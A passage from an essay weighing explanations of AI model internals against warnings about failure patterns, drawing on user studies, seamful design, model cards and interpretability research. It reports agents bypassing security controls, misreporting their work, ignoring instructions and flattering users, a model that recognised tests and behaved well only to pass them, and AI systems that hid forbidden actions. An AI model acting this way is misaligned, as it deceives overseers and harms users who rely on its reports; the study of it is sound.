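A fair test would give one group an explanation of the model's internals and another group an equally short and readable description of its failure patterns, then record how often each group followed the model's right and wrong answers. Several experiments come close, but each uses a substitute for at least one of the two explanations.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested confidence scores and feature explanations in two experiments. In the first, 72 people predicted whether someone in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000 a year. Some saw how many times out of 10 the model was correct "on individuals similar to this one", in messages much like those that Behzad and colleagues later tested. The number came from the model's own estimated probability, which the researchers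 had found to be accurate.

With these messages, people's trust followed the model's confidence more closely, even when they had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer. But their decisions didn't become more accurate. The researchers think this may be because people had too little knowledge that the model lacked.

Feature explanations showed how much each fact about a person contributed to the prediction. The researchers hoped that no single fact would stand out when the model was unsure, and that people would notice this and become cautious. The explanations had no perceivable effect on calibration.

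This result favours confidence scores, at least for trust. The comparison is a reasonable test of which display a designer should use, but a less fair test of the two kinds of content, because the confidence message states the chance of an error, while users have to infer it from a list of contributions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation design had limitations. A better display of the same contributions might have done more, since in the maze experiments a drawing worked and a list of directions didn't.

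*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested a different kind of detail about how an AI reaches its answer. With advice from GPT-5.1, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. Some saw a written explanation instead, and some saw both the separate verdicts and the explanation.

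| What participants saw | Right decisions | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| With an explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| With both | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Accuracy rose with each addition, though only the explanations had a statistically reliable effect on it. But the last two columns move in opposite directions, because people mostly agreed with the AI more often. They would still have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

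The separate verdicts could have warned people of possible errors when the photographs and the specifications conflicted. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether the two verdicts agreed or not, which let them isolate people's reaction to seeing a conflict. Showing the verdicts changed almost nothing when they disagreed. When they agreed, people took this as confirmation, and the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. In a real system, disagreement might well predict errors, but this experiment can't show whether people would then learn to use it, especially as they never found out whether their decisions were right.

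Neither addition strictly explains the model's internals. GPT-5.1 gave the separate verdicts in response to separate requests, so they weren't steps toward the overall verdict, and the written explanations were the model's arguments for its answers. Each addition also gave people more to read, and no group received an equal amount of neutral text. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of seeing more support for the advice.

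A visibly bad explanation may help people spot an error. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. Users don't have to understand the model to benefit from this; they only have to notice that the explanation contradicts itself. It won't help with errors that come with a coherent explanation.

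The cleanest comparison is the last of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments. They randomly assigned 800 people to see the model's formula, a warning, both, or neither. The warning, shown in red beside two apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms, said that this combination was unusual and asked people to take that into account. Since everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, the researchers could separate the effect of the warning from that of the formula.

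Among people who saw no warning in the fourth experiment, those with the formula again corrected the model's inflated prices less than those without it. In the first two experiments, participants had guessed the model's price just before giving their own. People who knew the formula guessed well, so they may have started from a number that was too high. The fourth experiment had no guessing step, so this can't explain its result.

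People who saw the warning moved further from the model's inflated prices. Among them, also seeing the formula made no significant difference. In principle, people who saw both had all the information they needed, since they knew that the layout was odd and that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom.

This result favours warnings, with some reservations. The researchers put the warning only on apartments that the model had badly overpriced, whereas an automatic detector of unusual cases would also flag some that the model had priced correctly. The warning was brief and hard to miss, while the formula stayed on screen for every apartment, so the two also differed in how much attention they demanded. Finally, the warning said that the apartment was unusual but not that the model tended to overprice such apartments, so it did not fully describe a failure pattern.

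The formula did help the researchers. They could see from it that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design apartments that it would overprice. They note that such cases would have been harder to find with a model they couldn't read. But they had time to study the formula and were looking for ways to make the model fail. The participants were trying to price an apartment and needed only one line of what the researchers had learned.

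## Can people who know a system's limits prevent harm and contest its decisions?

Besides accepting or rejecting an answer, a user who knows a system's limits can send a case for manual review, take away a program's permission to delete files, or explain to her manager why she isn't following the system's recommendation. Experiments that only count right answers don't measure most of these actions. There is a good argument that knowing a system's limits gives people more power to prevent harm, but little direct evidence that they then prevent it.

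### Seamful design

The argument draws on research into ubiquitous computing, the spread of connected computers into everyday places. Designers often try to make such technology "seamless", so that people don't have to think about how its parts fit together. Lincroft and colleagues trace a different view to the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who advocated systems with "beautiful seams". Matthew Chalmers and others developed this view into "seamful design".

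A classic example is a map of where a building's Wi-Fi is weak. Someone who checks it can pick a better seat before a video call, rather than discovering a dead spot when the call drops. The map helps her even though it doesn't improve the Wi-Fi or explain how a router works. It also leaves out a lot, such as the cables in the walls. No system reveals everything, so designers always have to choose what to show.

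Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Seamful XAI*, apply this idea to explainable AI. Here a seam is a mismatch between design and use, as when a system fails in South Asia because it learned from North American data. Most explanations help a user understand why a system gave a certain result. Ehsan and colleagues argue that if she knows about a seam, she can also understand why the system couldn't have taken something into account.

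### The customer with four loans

Their main example is an invented case based on loan officers' experiences. Nadia, a senior loan officer, uses a program called Loandao to help assess applications. Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers, applies for a loan, and the program rejects him. Nadia checks the explanation for the decision, which lists the features that mattered most, and nothing in it looks wrong.

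But the developers last updated the program in 2020, when applicants could have at most three active loans. A change in the regulations raised the limit to five in 2021, and Ahmed has four active loans.

If Nadia knew about this mismatch, she could ask for a manual review and raise a specific objection that her manager could check by comparing the date of the last update with the current rules. She would find it harder to argue from a low confidence score, which would show that the program may be wrong but not why. Ahmed might still be a poor risk for other reasons, so the mismatch doesn't prove that he should get the loan.

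She would also know which other cases to check. Suppose the program rejects 1,000 applicants a month, and 50 of them have four or five active loans. With the specific warning, she could review just those 50, whereas a general warning that the program may be out of date would give her reason to review all 1,000.

Ehsan and colleagues wrote the case to make their point, and a better explanation of the program's internals might have helped too. A list of features could include "active loans: 4" and still look normal, because lenders reasonably worry about customers with many loans. If the screen had shown "rejected because the limit is three", Nadia might have spotted the outdated rule, provided she knew the new one. A program that follows written rules could easily display that reason, but it would be much harder to extract from a neural network that had learned the limit from old decisions.

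The obvious remedy is to update the program, but Ehsan and colleagues note that updates can lag behind policy changes, sometimes for regulatory reasons. The bank could warn its staff in the meantime.

### How to find seams and decide which to show

Ehsan and colleagues propose a process with three steps, which a team can start before anyone uses the system and repeat after its release.

1. The team imagines breakdowns. They ask what could go wrong, and for whom. A junior loan officer, for instance, might accept a rejection that Nadia would question.
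2. The team traces each breakdown to possible seams by asking what they could do to make it happen. This trick comes from a method that engineers use to anticipate failures in fields such as nuclear power. The team looks for causes at six stages of the system's life: collecting data, training, testing, entering data during use, acting on the output, and updating the system. They write down each seam as an expectation and a reality, such as "We expected the limit to stay at three, but regulators raised it to five."
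3. The team chooses which seams to show to users, for example on a card on the screen. A seam qualifies if it passes at least one of three tests: actionability, contestability and appropriation.

Information is actionable if it helps the user take an informed action on the AI's recommendation. Nadia's mismatch is actionable because she can request a review. Other seams might lead a loan officer to consult a colleague, or to advise a customer to correct a credit report.

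Information about a system's limits helps people contest its decisions if it gives them grounds to reject those decisions. Participants in one study gave the example of radiotherapy-planning software trained on North American data. South Asian hospitals commonly give higher doses per session, partly because of power cuts. If doctors there knew where the data came from, they could resist pressure to accept the software's plans unchanged.

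Information supports appropriation if it helps a user adapt the output in a way that the designers didn't plan. The same doctors might use the software's plan as a first draft and adjust it to local practice. A loan officer in the study suggested that if hiding applicants' race had made the AI's decisions less fair, users could "fiddle with the input" to get fairer ones. This is riskier, because an officer who changes the inputs until she likes the result may introduce her own bias, and a colleague who later reads the file might not realise that she had changed them.

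These tests are fairly lenient, because a seam can pass without anyone checking whether it is real, how often it matters, or whether the bank lets Nadia act on it. One participant wanted to know whether a seam affected 35% or 10% of the AI's decisions, so teams could start with the most important ones. Others wanted each card to recommend an action, especially for less experienced users.

### What happened when people tried the process

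Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people, mostly researchers, product managers, designers and data scientists. Only five were loan officers. In online sessions lasting about an hour, each participant worked through the loan case and then applied the idea to their own field. One described an airline's pricing algorithm built on data from before Covid. Travel agents who knew this could have avoided both trusting its prices blindly and rejecting them all.

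The participants wrote down 85 seams and chose to show 47 of them. Only one person had known anything about seamful design beforehand, but everyone found at least one seam, so people can learn the process quickly. Participants generally liked it, and several said it helped them work out what to do about a list of possible harms, which other methods had left them to figure out for themselves.

However, this was a design exercise that gathered people's judgments, and Ehsan and colleagues call their findings "formative rather than evaluative". They didn't measure whether the process prevented harm. Nobody compared loan officers who had the cards with those who didn't, or counted the wrongful rejections they caught. The researchers had also told participants why seams could give users more power before asking them to explain how each seam did so.

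The study also couldn't check whether the seams were real, because the program was fictional. People can easily misdescribe a system's weaknesses, and the students in Johnson and colleagues' experiment often did so even when looking at a model's actual errors. A team that starts from imagined errors has even more reason to test its ideas. Some are easy to test. For example, anyone with access to a program's loan limit and the current regulations can check whether they match.

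### Which failures of AI agents do users notice?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or sending emails, so its user may see only the end result. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities to study what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents. They identified 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent ignoring an instruction or reporting work it hadn't done. They left out cases where the agent simply wasn't capable enough.

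In July and August 2026, they asked 73 experienced users about these failures. Each person read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 kinds and said whether they had experienced each one, how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and what they would do about it.

People were most familiar with failures they could see in the agent's replies. Fifteen of the 17 people asked about it had experienced an agent deferring to their opinion against the evidence. Only 5 of 17 had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, and only 1 of 14 had experienced one exposing private information. Yet people rated these last two failures the most serious, at 4.2 and 4.1 out of 5.

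Across the 23 kinds of failure, people generally expected the ones they considered more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This may be partly because people assume that a hidden failure must be worse. The figures for experience could also be too low for hard-to-notice failures, because people can't report a security breach they never noticed.

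The study also gives a reason to give people a list of known failures. Before reading the scenarios, participants had to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind being studied. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 81% of those who later read about it had experienced it. If regular users can't easily recall what agents get wrong, beginners are unlikely to think of these failures when setting up a task.

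Participants suggested three main ways to prevent a failure from recurring. The most common, at 36% of suggestions, was to change the agent's instructions. People tended to restrict an agent's permissions when it had overstepped its authority, and to check its work by hand when it had misreported that work. One participant now always reviews the code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

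Restricting an agent's permissions can work even if the user would never notice the failure. Someone who knows that agents sometimes bypass security controls can keep them away from systems where that would be dangerous. Instructions protect less well because an agent may ignore them. Ignored instructions made up 13% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit. This may be improving, since the share of reports in which an agent departed from its instructions or from the expected plan fell from 31% to 21% over 18 months.

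People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who hadn't, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to deal with such failures. But the researchers recruited people who use agents often, so they probably missed those who had stopped using agents after a failure. Participants also described what they remembered doing or expected to do, so we don't know how many failures their precautions would prevent.

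### Could a warning shift the blame to the user?

Suppose the bank tells Nadia about the outdated loan limit but expects her to process an application every five minutes and questions her whenever she overrides the program. She follows the program, Ahmed complains, and the bank replies that it had warned Nadia. The warning has given her more responsibility but no more time or authority.

Agents create a similar problem. Mittal and colleagues say that the person who delegates a task has to notice failures that she is poorly placed to detect. Some products show every step the agent took, but the user then has to read a long log and work out which steps matter. She may not have time for this, since she probably used an agent to save time. The researchers suggest previewing the agent's plan before it starts, organising its actions by goal, and showing evidence such as screenshots afterwards.

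Hiding a system's limits wouldn't protect users from blame either. Some of Ehsan and colleagues' participants said people often assume that they must be at fault and the AI must be right. If Nadia doesn't know about the outdated limit, she may still be blamed for rejecting Ahmed, even though she had no chance to prevent the rejection.

So the objection is more a reason to give users the time and authority to act on what they learn than a reason to keep quiet. The bank could also automatically send every rejected applicant with four or five loans for manual review, which would be better than a warning because it wouldn't depend on Nadia remembering it. A company that publishes a warning about a problem it could easily fix deserves suspicion. Ehsan and colleagues similarly expect developers to use the list of seams to fix what they can, and to warn users about the rest.

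It is unclear how often warnings shift blame in practice. The ruling against Air Canada over its chatbot suggests that they don't always shift legal responsibility.

### People who never see the warning

Ahmed has the most at stake in the loan case, but the card is for Nadia. Ehsan and colleagues explicitly define "user" as the loan officer, not the applicant. If Nadia is busy or doesn't care, Ahmed doesn't benefit from the bank's knowledge of the problem.

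An explanation of the program's internals might even mislead him. If the bank accurately tells him that the program rejected him for having too many active loans, he might pay one off early, at some cost, to meet a limit that no longer exists. He needs to know that the program is applying an old rule, because then he could ask for a review himself.

A bank might hesitate to send Ahmed that message, whatever the law requires it to disclose, because it would be admitting a fault in writing and would probably get more appeals. But Ahmed has a stronger motive than anyone else to follow up on the error, so telling him may be one of the cheapest ways for the bank to catch it.

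Agents can also affect people who never chose to use them. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' data reported that an agent had revealed customers' names and reservation times. A warning shown only to the business couldn't have helped those customers protect themselves, and they may not have known that the business used an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most don't disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI. People who don't know they are dealing with an AI can't take its limits into account.

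### Who decides what to reveal?

Companies usually decide which limits to disclose, and they may prefer to hide the embarrassing ones. Participants in Ehsan and colleagues' study foresaw this problem, and one asked who would win if the product team's sales plans conflicted with the ethics team's goals. The researchers' process doesn't settle this, and they even suggest that a team with too many seams could rank them by how well they fit the company's business goals. A bank that did this might hide the seams that would lead to expensive reviews.

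Companies can also mislead people without meaning to. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment in which people watched three robots cross a field of boulders and lava. The robots behaved identically but displayed different explanations. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible action was.

The numbers impressed participants more than they should have. Participants who knew about AI associated the numbers with logical thinking, even when they couldn't interpret them. Those with no AI background thought that something so hard to understand must be intelligent. The researchers hadn't intended to deceive anyone, but they warn that a company acting in bad faith could exploit the effect. It could show users many impressive figures from inside the model without ever mentioning where the model fails.

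On the other hand, being open about a system's limits can be good for business. Google PAIR's *Set the right expectations*, a page of advice for designers, recommends making an AI's limitations clear, especially when the stakes are high. It argues that people may use a product more in the long term if they aren't disappointed after trusting it too much at first. The page offers no evidence for this, but Beggiato and Krems's study of cruise control is consistent with it.

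Outsiders can also find some limits without the company's help, by testing a system or by collecting users' complaints, as Mittal and colleagues did. But they would struggle to find a fault in a program like Loandao, which runs inside a bank.

### How fully do developers document limitations?

Many developers describe their models in a model card, a document covering, for example, intended use, performance and limitations. Google researchers proposed model cards in 2019, and these cards are now the main form of documentation on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About a third of the models there had no card, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

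Several studies have examined the content of existing model cards. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the most downloaded models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a program to extract information from each model's page. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, analysed the text of hundreds of thousands of cards. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a manual inspection, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) looks at a few popular cards.

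| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 | 75.2% had safety-specific fields |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | 16.7% had technical limitations, 9.8% a safety-risk assessment |
| Rao and colleagues | 450,000 cards, July 2024 | 14% mentioned risks |
| *Model Hubs and Beyond* | 500 cards | 96% lacked details on bias, risks and limitations |
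| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards | 12 had content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse |

The results differ partly because the studies used different samples. The most downloaded models often come from large companies, while the bigger samples include many small projects. The studies also measured different things, and a model card can have a field about safety without any specific information about where the model fails.

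Erfan and colleagues' figures may be too low, because their extraction program probably missed some information. It recorded no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although *Learning From the Best* mentions a well-known image generator whose card has a section on intended use. Even so, most cards evidently contain little about limitations.

Model cards often describe limitations too vaguely for users to act on. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections frequently rely on statements such as "may generate harmful content", without describing any failures that developers have observed or the conditions that make them more likely. Such a statement would fail all three of Ehsan and colleagues' tests, because it doesn't tell users what to do, give them grounds for rejecting a particular output, or help them adapt the model to their work. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) similarly found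 that the 100 cards it covers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

Much of the text is also copied. Of the cards in Rao and colleagues' sample that mentioned risks, 96% had a risk section identical to one in a set of just 2,672 cards. Copying is sometimes reasonable, since a slightly modified model may share the original's weaknesses. But modifying a model can also change its weaknesses, and a developer who pastes in the old text may never have checked whether it still applies.

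Large companies aren't necessarily more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about their models and practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed, but the questions and the set of companies also changed, so the fall can't be attributed to secrecy alone. The index is only a rough guide to whether users learn about models' weaknesses, because many of its questions concern matters such as training data and energy use, and the 2025 edition merged limitations into a broader category of risks.

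Safety documentation is also limited for AI agents, whose most serious failures may be the hardest to notice. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself. In most cases, a user would therefore have to guess whether an agent tends to bypass security controls, or find out by using it.

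Better documentation can change how people choose a model. Rao and colleagues built a tool that drafts a risk report from existing model cards and records of real incidents. The report lists the risks of each use and ways to reduce them. They asked 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two AI models for a task. With the new reports, people gave better reasons and decided more cautiously than with ordinary model cards. The study didn't examine the chosen models in use, so it can't show whether these choices led to less harm. The tool also relies on problems reported elsewhere, so someone still has to test whether a particular model has them.

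Even a perfect model card would not have helped Nadia, because the limit of three was correct when the developers last updated the program. Of the 47 seams that participants in Ehsan and colleagues' study chose to show, 35 arose after release, from the data that people enter, the way they use the output, or a missed update. A model's developer often can't see these seams. The bank would have to write Nadia's warning itself, and remove it once someone had updated the program.

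## Which kind of transparency serves people better?

A card on a loan officer's screen has room for a few sentences, and somebody has to decide what goes in them. The case for filling them with the program's limits has three premises:

1. People who use an AI system have to decide when to rely on it.
2. Information about where it fails bears directly on that decision.
3. Information about how it works bears on it only through inferences that few users can make.

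Few people would deny the first premise, though it leaves out those who are affected by a system but never use it, such as loan applicants. The second is plausible too. A dermatologist who knows that ink causes false alarms can tell which results to doubt. She may have no better alternative for those cases, but explaining the network's internals wouldn't give her one either. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

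### What would a student do with neuron #2142?

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, support something close to the third premise with a true story. In February 2023, a high-school student they call Nadeem wanted to know if he could use ChatGPT for his homework. Ehsan, a relative, tested it first by asking for a summary of a paper he and Riedl had written. The summary was coherent, but ChatGPT had made up the authors' names and the publication details. Ehsan noticed the names immediately, but he almost missed that ChatGPT had added a "cultural" dimension to the paper's framework, which has only two dimensions, social and technical.

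OpenAI has published research on what makes individual neurons in a language model activate. Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing this about neuron #2142 would have helped Nadeem with his homework, and clearly think it wouldn't have. ChatGPT's users can't inspect its neurons, and most couldn't interpret the raw numbers. A plain warning would have been more useful: "ChatGPT often invents names and references, and sometimes adds plausible points that aren't in the text." Even then, Nadeem would have had to read the paper to check the summary, which he was hoping to avoid.

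Some explanations of how a system works are more useful than a description of a single neuron. It might have helped Nadeem to know that ChatGPT, in early 2023, wrote its answers by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, without looking anything up. He could have understood that in ten seconds, and might have guessed that it would supply a likely-sounding author when it didn't have the real one. So the third premise is too strong. But ChatGPT wrote its correct sentences in the same way, so someone who knew only how it worked couldn't have said whether the names or the number of dimensions were more likely to be wrong. Guessing that it would get the author wrong seems easy mostly because we already know where it failed.

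Ehsan and Riedl want designers to provide more than warnings. They judge information by its actionability, meaning what a user can do with it, and suggest several kinds that pass this test without showing how the model works inside. One is a record of what colleagues did. In their example, a salesman called Aziz offers a client the price that an AI tool recommends. The tool lists the main features behind the price, and Aziz is confident in it, but the client finds the price too high and walks out. Aziz might have offered less if he had seen that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendation, or that a director had sold the product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. Ehsan and Riedl report that such records helped users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare calibrate their trust.

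Colleagues' rejections are weaker evidence than counted errors, because the colleagues could all share the same mistaken hunch. But their rejections could reveal a change in the market long before anyone repeats a formal test.

Another suggestion is to question the model further, using a program that breaks the user's question into smaller ones whose answers she can check more easily. If the model makes up answers to those, she has reason to doubt its answer to the original question. Nadeem could have asked ChatGPT who wrote the paper and compared the answer with the title page. According to Ehsan and Riedl, questioning a model this way made people better at judging whether to trust an answer.

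### Why it is hard to explain internals in the time available

A more formal reason for doubting that users will make the inference comes from Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*. They treat explanation as a search. The explainer brings up one concept after another until she finds one that the listener shares, and then builds a bridge from it to the new idea. In the simplest version of their model, where every concept connects directly to every other,

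expected number of attempts = N ÷ (K + 1)

Here N is the number of concepts the explainer has, and K is how many of them the listener shares. If an engineer has 1,000 concepts and a doctor shares 99 of them, they should need 10 attempts on average, or 100 if the doctor shares only 9.

Few conversations last that long. Each failure also makes continuing look less worthwhile, because it suggests that the two people have little in common. Suppose the doctor initially thinks she is equally likely to share 100 of the remaining 999 concepts or none of them. Her next attempt has a 5% chance of success. After ten failures, she should put the chance at about 2.6%, and she may reasonably give up even if the shared concepts exist, so an explanation can fail even when both people are honest and want it to succeed.

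Truong and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Doctors are familiar with second opinions, so that comparison would be a good way to explain the system to them. An engineer might start with the mathematics and never reach the comparison.

Explaining can be easier than it is in the model, because good teachers don't try one concept after another, and once somebody has thought of the comparison with second opinions, every other engineer can reuse it. The model also applies to explanations of failures. But a failure pattern describes a group of cases that users see, so a warning can start with things users already know, such as ink, bathrooms or active loans. An explanation of a network's internals has to start with things like activations, which most users have never heard of. This difference supports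 the third premise better than neuron #2142 does. Even a successful explanation may leave the hardest step to the user, as the apartment formula did.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses this example to argue that medicine often relies on treatments nobody can fully explain, as long as careful studies show they work. He would hold diagnostic AI to much the same standard, asking for evidence that a system is accurate for a particular purpose before asking how it works.

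Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion two years later in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. A heat map can show which part of an X-ray influenced a result, but the doctor has to guess what about that part mattered. She may well assume it was whatever she would have looked for herself. Ghassemi and her colleagues consider such explanations too unreliable to justify a decision about an individual patient, and recommend thorough validation instead.

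Validation supports the case for explaining failures only if it reports more than average performance. The melanoma network had European approval as a medical device, but ink still caused it to make errors. The leaflet in a box of pills is a better model than the trial's headline result, because it lists who shouldn't take the drug and what to watch out for, usually with little about how the drug works. The comparison is limited, though, because aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, whereas an update to a network can make a list of its failures out of date.

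### What a list of failures leaves out

A list of failures covers only those that somebody has tested for or noticed. Before the ink study, an honest list of the melanoma network's failures might not have mentioned ink. But someone who had studied what the network responded to might have seen that it was reacting to the skin around the lesion, and could then have suspected ink, rulers, plasters and anything else that appears next to a mole.

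Truong and colleagues consider trust a poor substitute for understanding, because people who merely trust what they hear can't adapt it to new circumstances. A user who has memorised a warning without knowing the reason for it can't adapt it either.

Nobody has a complete account of a large network's internals either. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems and now measures its progress by experiment. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. For now, studying internals can suggest failures to test for, but it can't show that a list of failures is complete.

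Changing conditions are a problem for both kinds of explanation. Ehsan and Riedl point out that a model can reflect only what is in its training data, so examining it won't reveal what has since changed in the world. An engineer could find the three-loan limit inside Loandao, the loan program in the earlier example, and see nothing wrong with it unless she knew the regulations had changed. A list of failures from 2020 wouldn't have included the problem either. Changing conditions are therefore a reason to test again and listen to complaints.

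### A model that recognises tests

A list of failures can also be wrong because the model behaves differently during tests. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, it found that the rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers want) had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

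Anthropic's researchers then used a steering vector for this awareness, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted the vector while the model was running, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

This is probably the best argument for studying internals. The original tests found no failures to list, and more tests of the same kind would have found none either. Testers could try more realistic situations, but a model that is good at recognising tests may recognise those too. They could also wait to see what the model does after release, but any harm would then be real.

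Someone who prefers failure information can still point out that the researchers used the model's internals to repair a test, and that the test measured how often the model behaved badly. The 8% is also not the rate users would encounter, because the subtraction only partly removed the problem and may have changed the model in other ways, and because alignment tests often put models in unusual situations. Learning about the steering vector would help a user no more than the neuron helped Nadeem. She would need to know what the model did in the cases where it failed and what triggered the failures.

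### What does the bank owe someone it refuses?

An error rate is a poor answer to someone who asks why the bank turned him down. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in their 2018 article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, discuss several reasons for wanting an explanation. People may deserve one out of respect, they may be able to use it to get a different result, and it may help others judge whether the decision had a sound basis. An error rate neither gives people the explanation they may be owed nor helps them get a different result. Selbst and Barocas add that a model's rules can be readable and still make no intuitive sense, in which case people may also need to know why the developers built it that way.

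Cynthia Rudin takes a more radical position in a 2019 article whose title begins *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that for important decisions, developers should use models simple enough to read, and that this often reduces accuracy little or not at all. Methods that explain a complex model after the fact only approximate it, so their explanations can be wrong. The apartment experiments suggest that a busy loan officer might not benefit much from a readable model, but an applicant's lawyer or a regulator might benefit, since they would have more time and a reason to look for faults.

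Some reasons are much more useful than others. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected loan applicant who gets a list of the 100 most important features, when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval. Telling the applicant about the $200 would be a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would have reversed the decision. It's much easier to act on than the list.

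Even an explanation that faithfully describes a model's decision may not tell people what they want to know. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model can make accurate predictions from features that are correlated with repayment but don't cause it. A customer who changes one of those features may get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it.

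A bank can also choose which true reasons to give. In another of their examples, the bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a request for $100,000 less. All of this is accurate, but the bank deliberately leaves out the fact she would most want to know, which is that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man.

In principle, counting errors could expose this. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply who would all have repaid their loans, and the program refuses 200 of the women and 100 of the men. A table of errors would show the difference, which a refused woman couldn't see from her own letter. But the bank would struggle to produce that table, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could lend to some of them to find out, but that would be expensive. For wrongful refusals,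 then, information about failures may be harder to get than information about what the program weighs.

Someone who argues for explaining failures can accept all of this, because the applicant isn't deciding whether to rely on the program; the bank has already decided to. The example shows that an argument about users doesn't settle what the bank should tell everyone else.

### A division of labour

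The two sides mostly have different people in mind, which suggests a third position: developers and auditors study a model's internals and tell users about the limits they find. Martens and colleagues similarly think that a good explanation depends on who gets it and why. Developers want to debug and improve a model, regulators want evidence that it complies with the law, and customers may want a simple account of a decision.

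The apartment researchers had already worked this way when they studied the formula themselves and gave some participants only a short warning.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is the best recent source of evidence on what studying models' internals can now achieve. It describes the work of Anthropic's team as of December 2026. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, by breaking a model into interpretable parts and describing how they interact to produce behaviour. It now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

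One reason for the change is that developers may be losing an easier way to catch problems, reading what a model writes as it reasons. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers can see less of a model's reasoning in what it writes, they will have to examine its internal activity more often.

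Another reason is that there is more to investigate. Lindsey mentions cases where AI systems, including Claude, attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why they did this, investigators need to know what was happening inside the model when it acted and which features of the situation drove its decision.

Translating an AI model's internal activity into text is proving workable, according to Lindsey, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. The agents did better with these translations than without them, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

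All of this fits the division of labour well. Specialists with full access to a model can't yet explain it completely, so it would be strange to expect users to rely on such an explanation. But specialists can find problems that ordinary tests miss, and an investigation might lead to a warning such as "On long tasks, this model has sometimes hidden that it broke a rule, so check the log as well as its summary." Lindsey lists clear public communication about the causes of misalignment among the things now needed, so the team evidently doesn't see its findings as purely internal.

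Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes bringing the two groups closer together. Experts in a field such as medicine would ask questions about a model's behaviour, get answers in the terms of their field, and order specific corrections, without having to know how AI systems work internally. A dermatologist could ask whether ink affects the melanoma scores instead of waiting for a study. This is still a research agenda with eight open questions, and the answers experts get would need checking like any other explanation.

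The division of labour has weaknesses. A finding from inside a model, such as a low score from a probe, is only a suspicion until somebody tests it on ordinary cases. Users also depend on the developer to tell them what it finds, and the developer may prefer not to. Independent auditors could help, but companies keep the internals of most leading models private.

A warning should also give the cause of a failure when the user can act on that information, as Nadia, the loan officer, could with the outdated loan limit.

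### What European law requires

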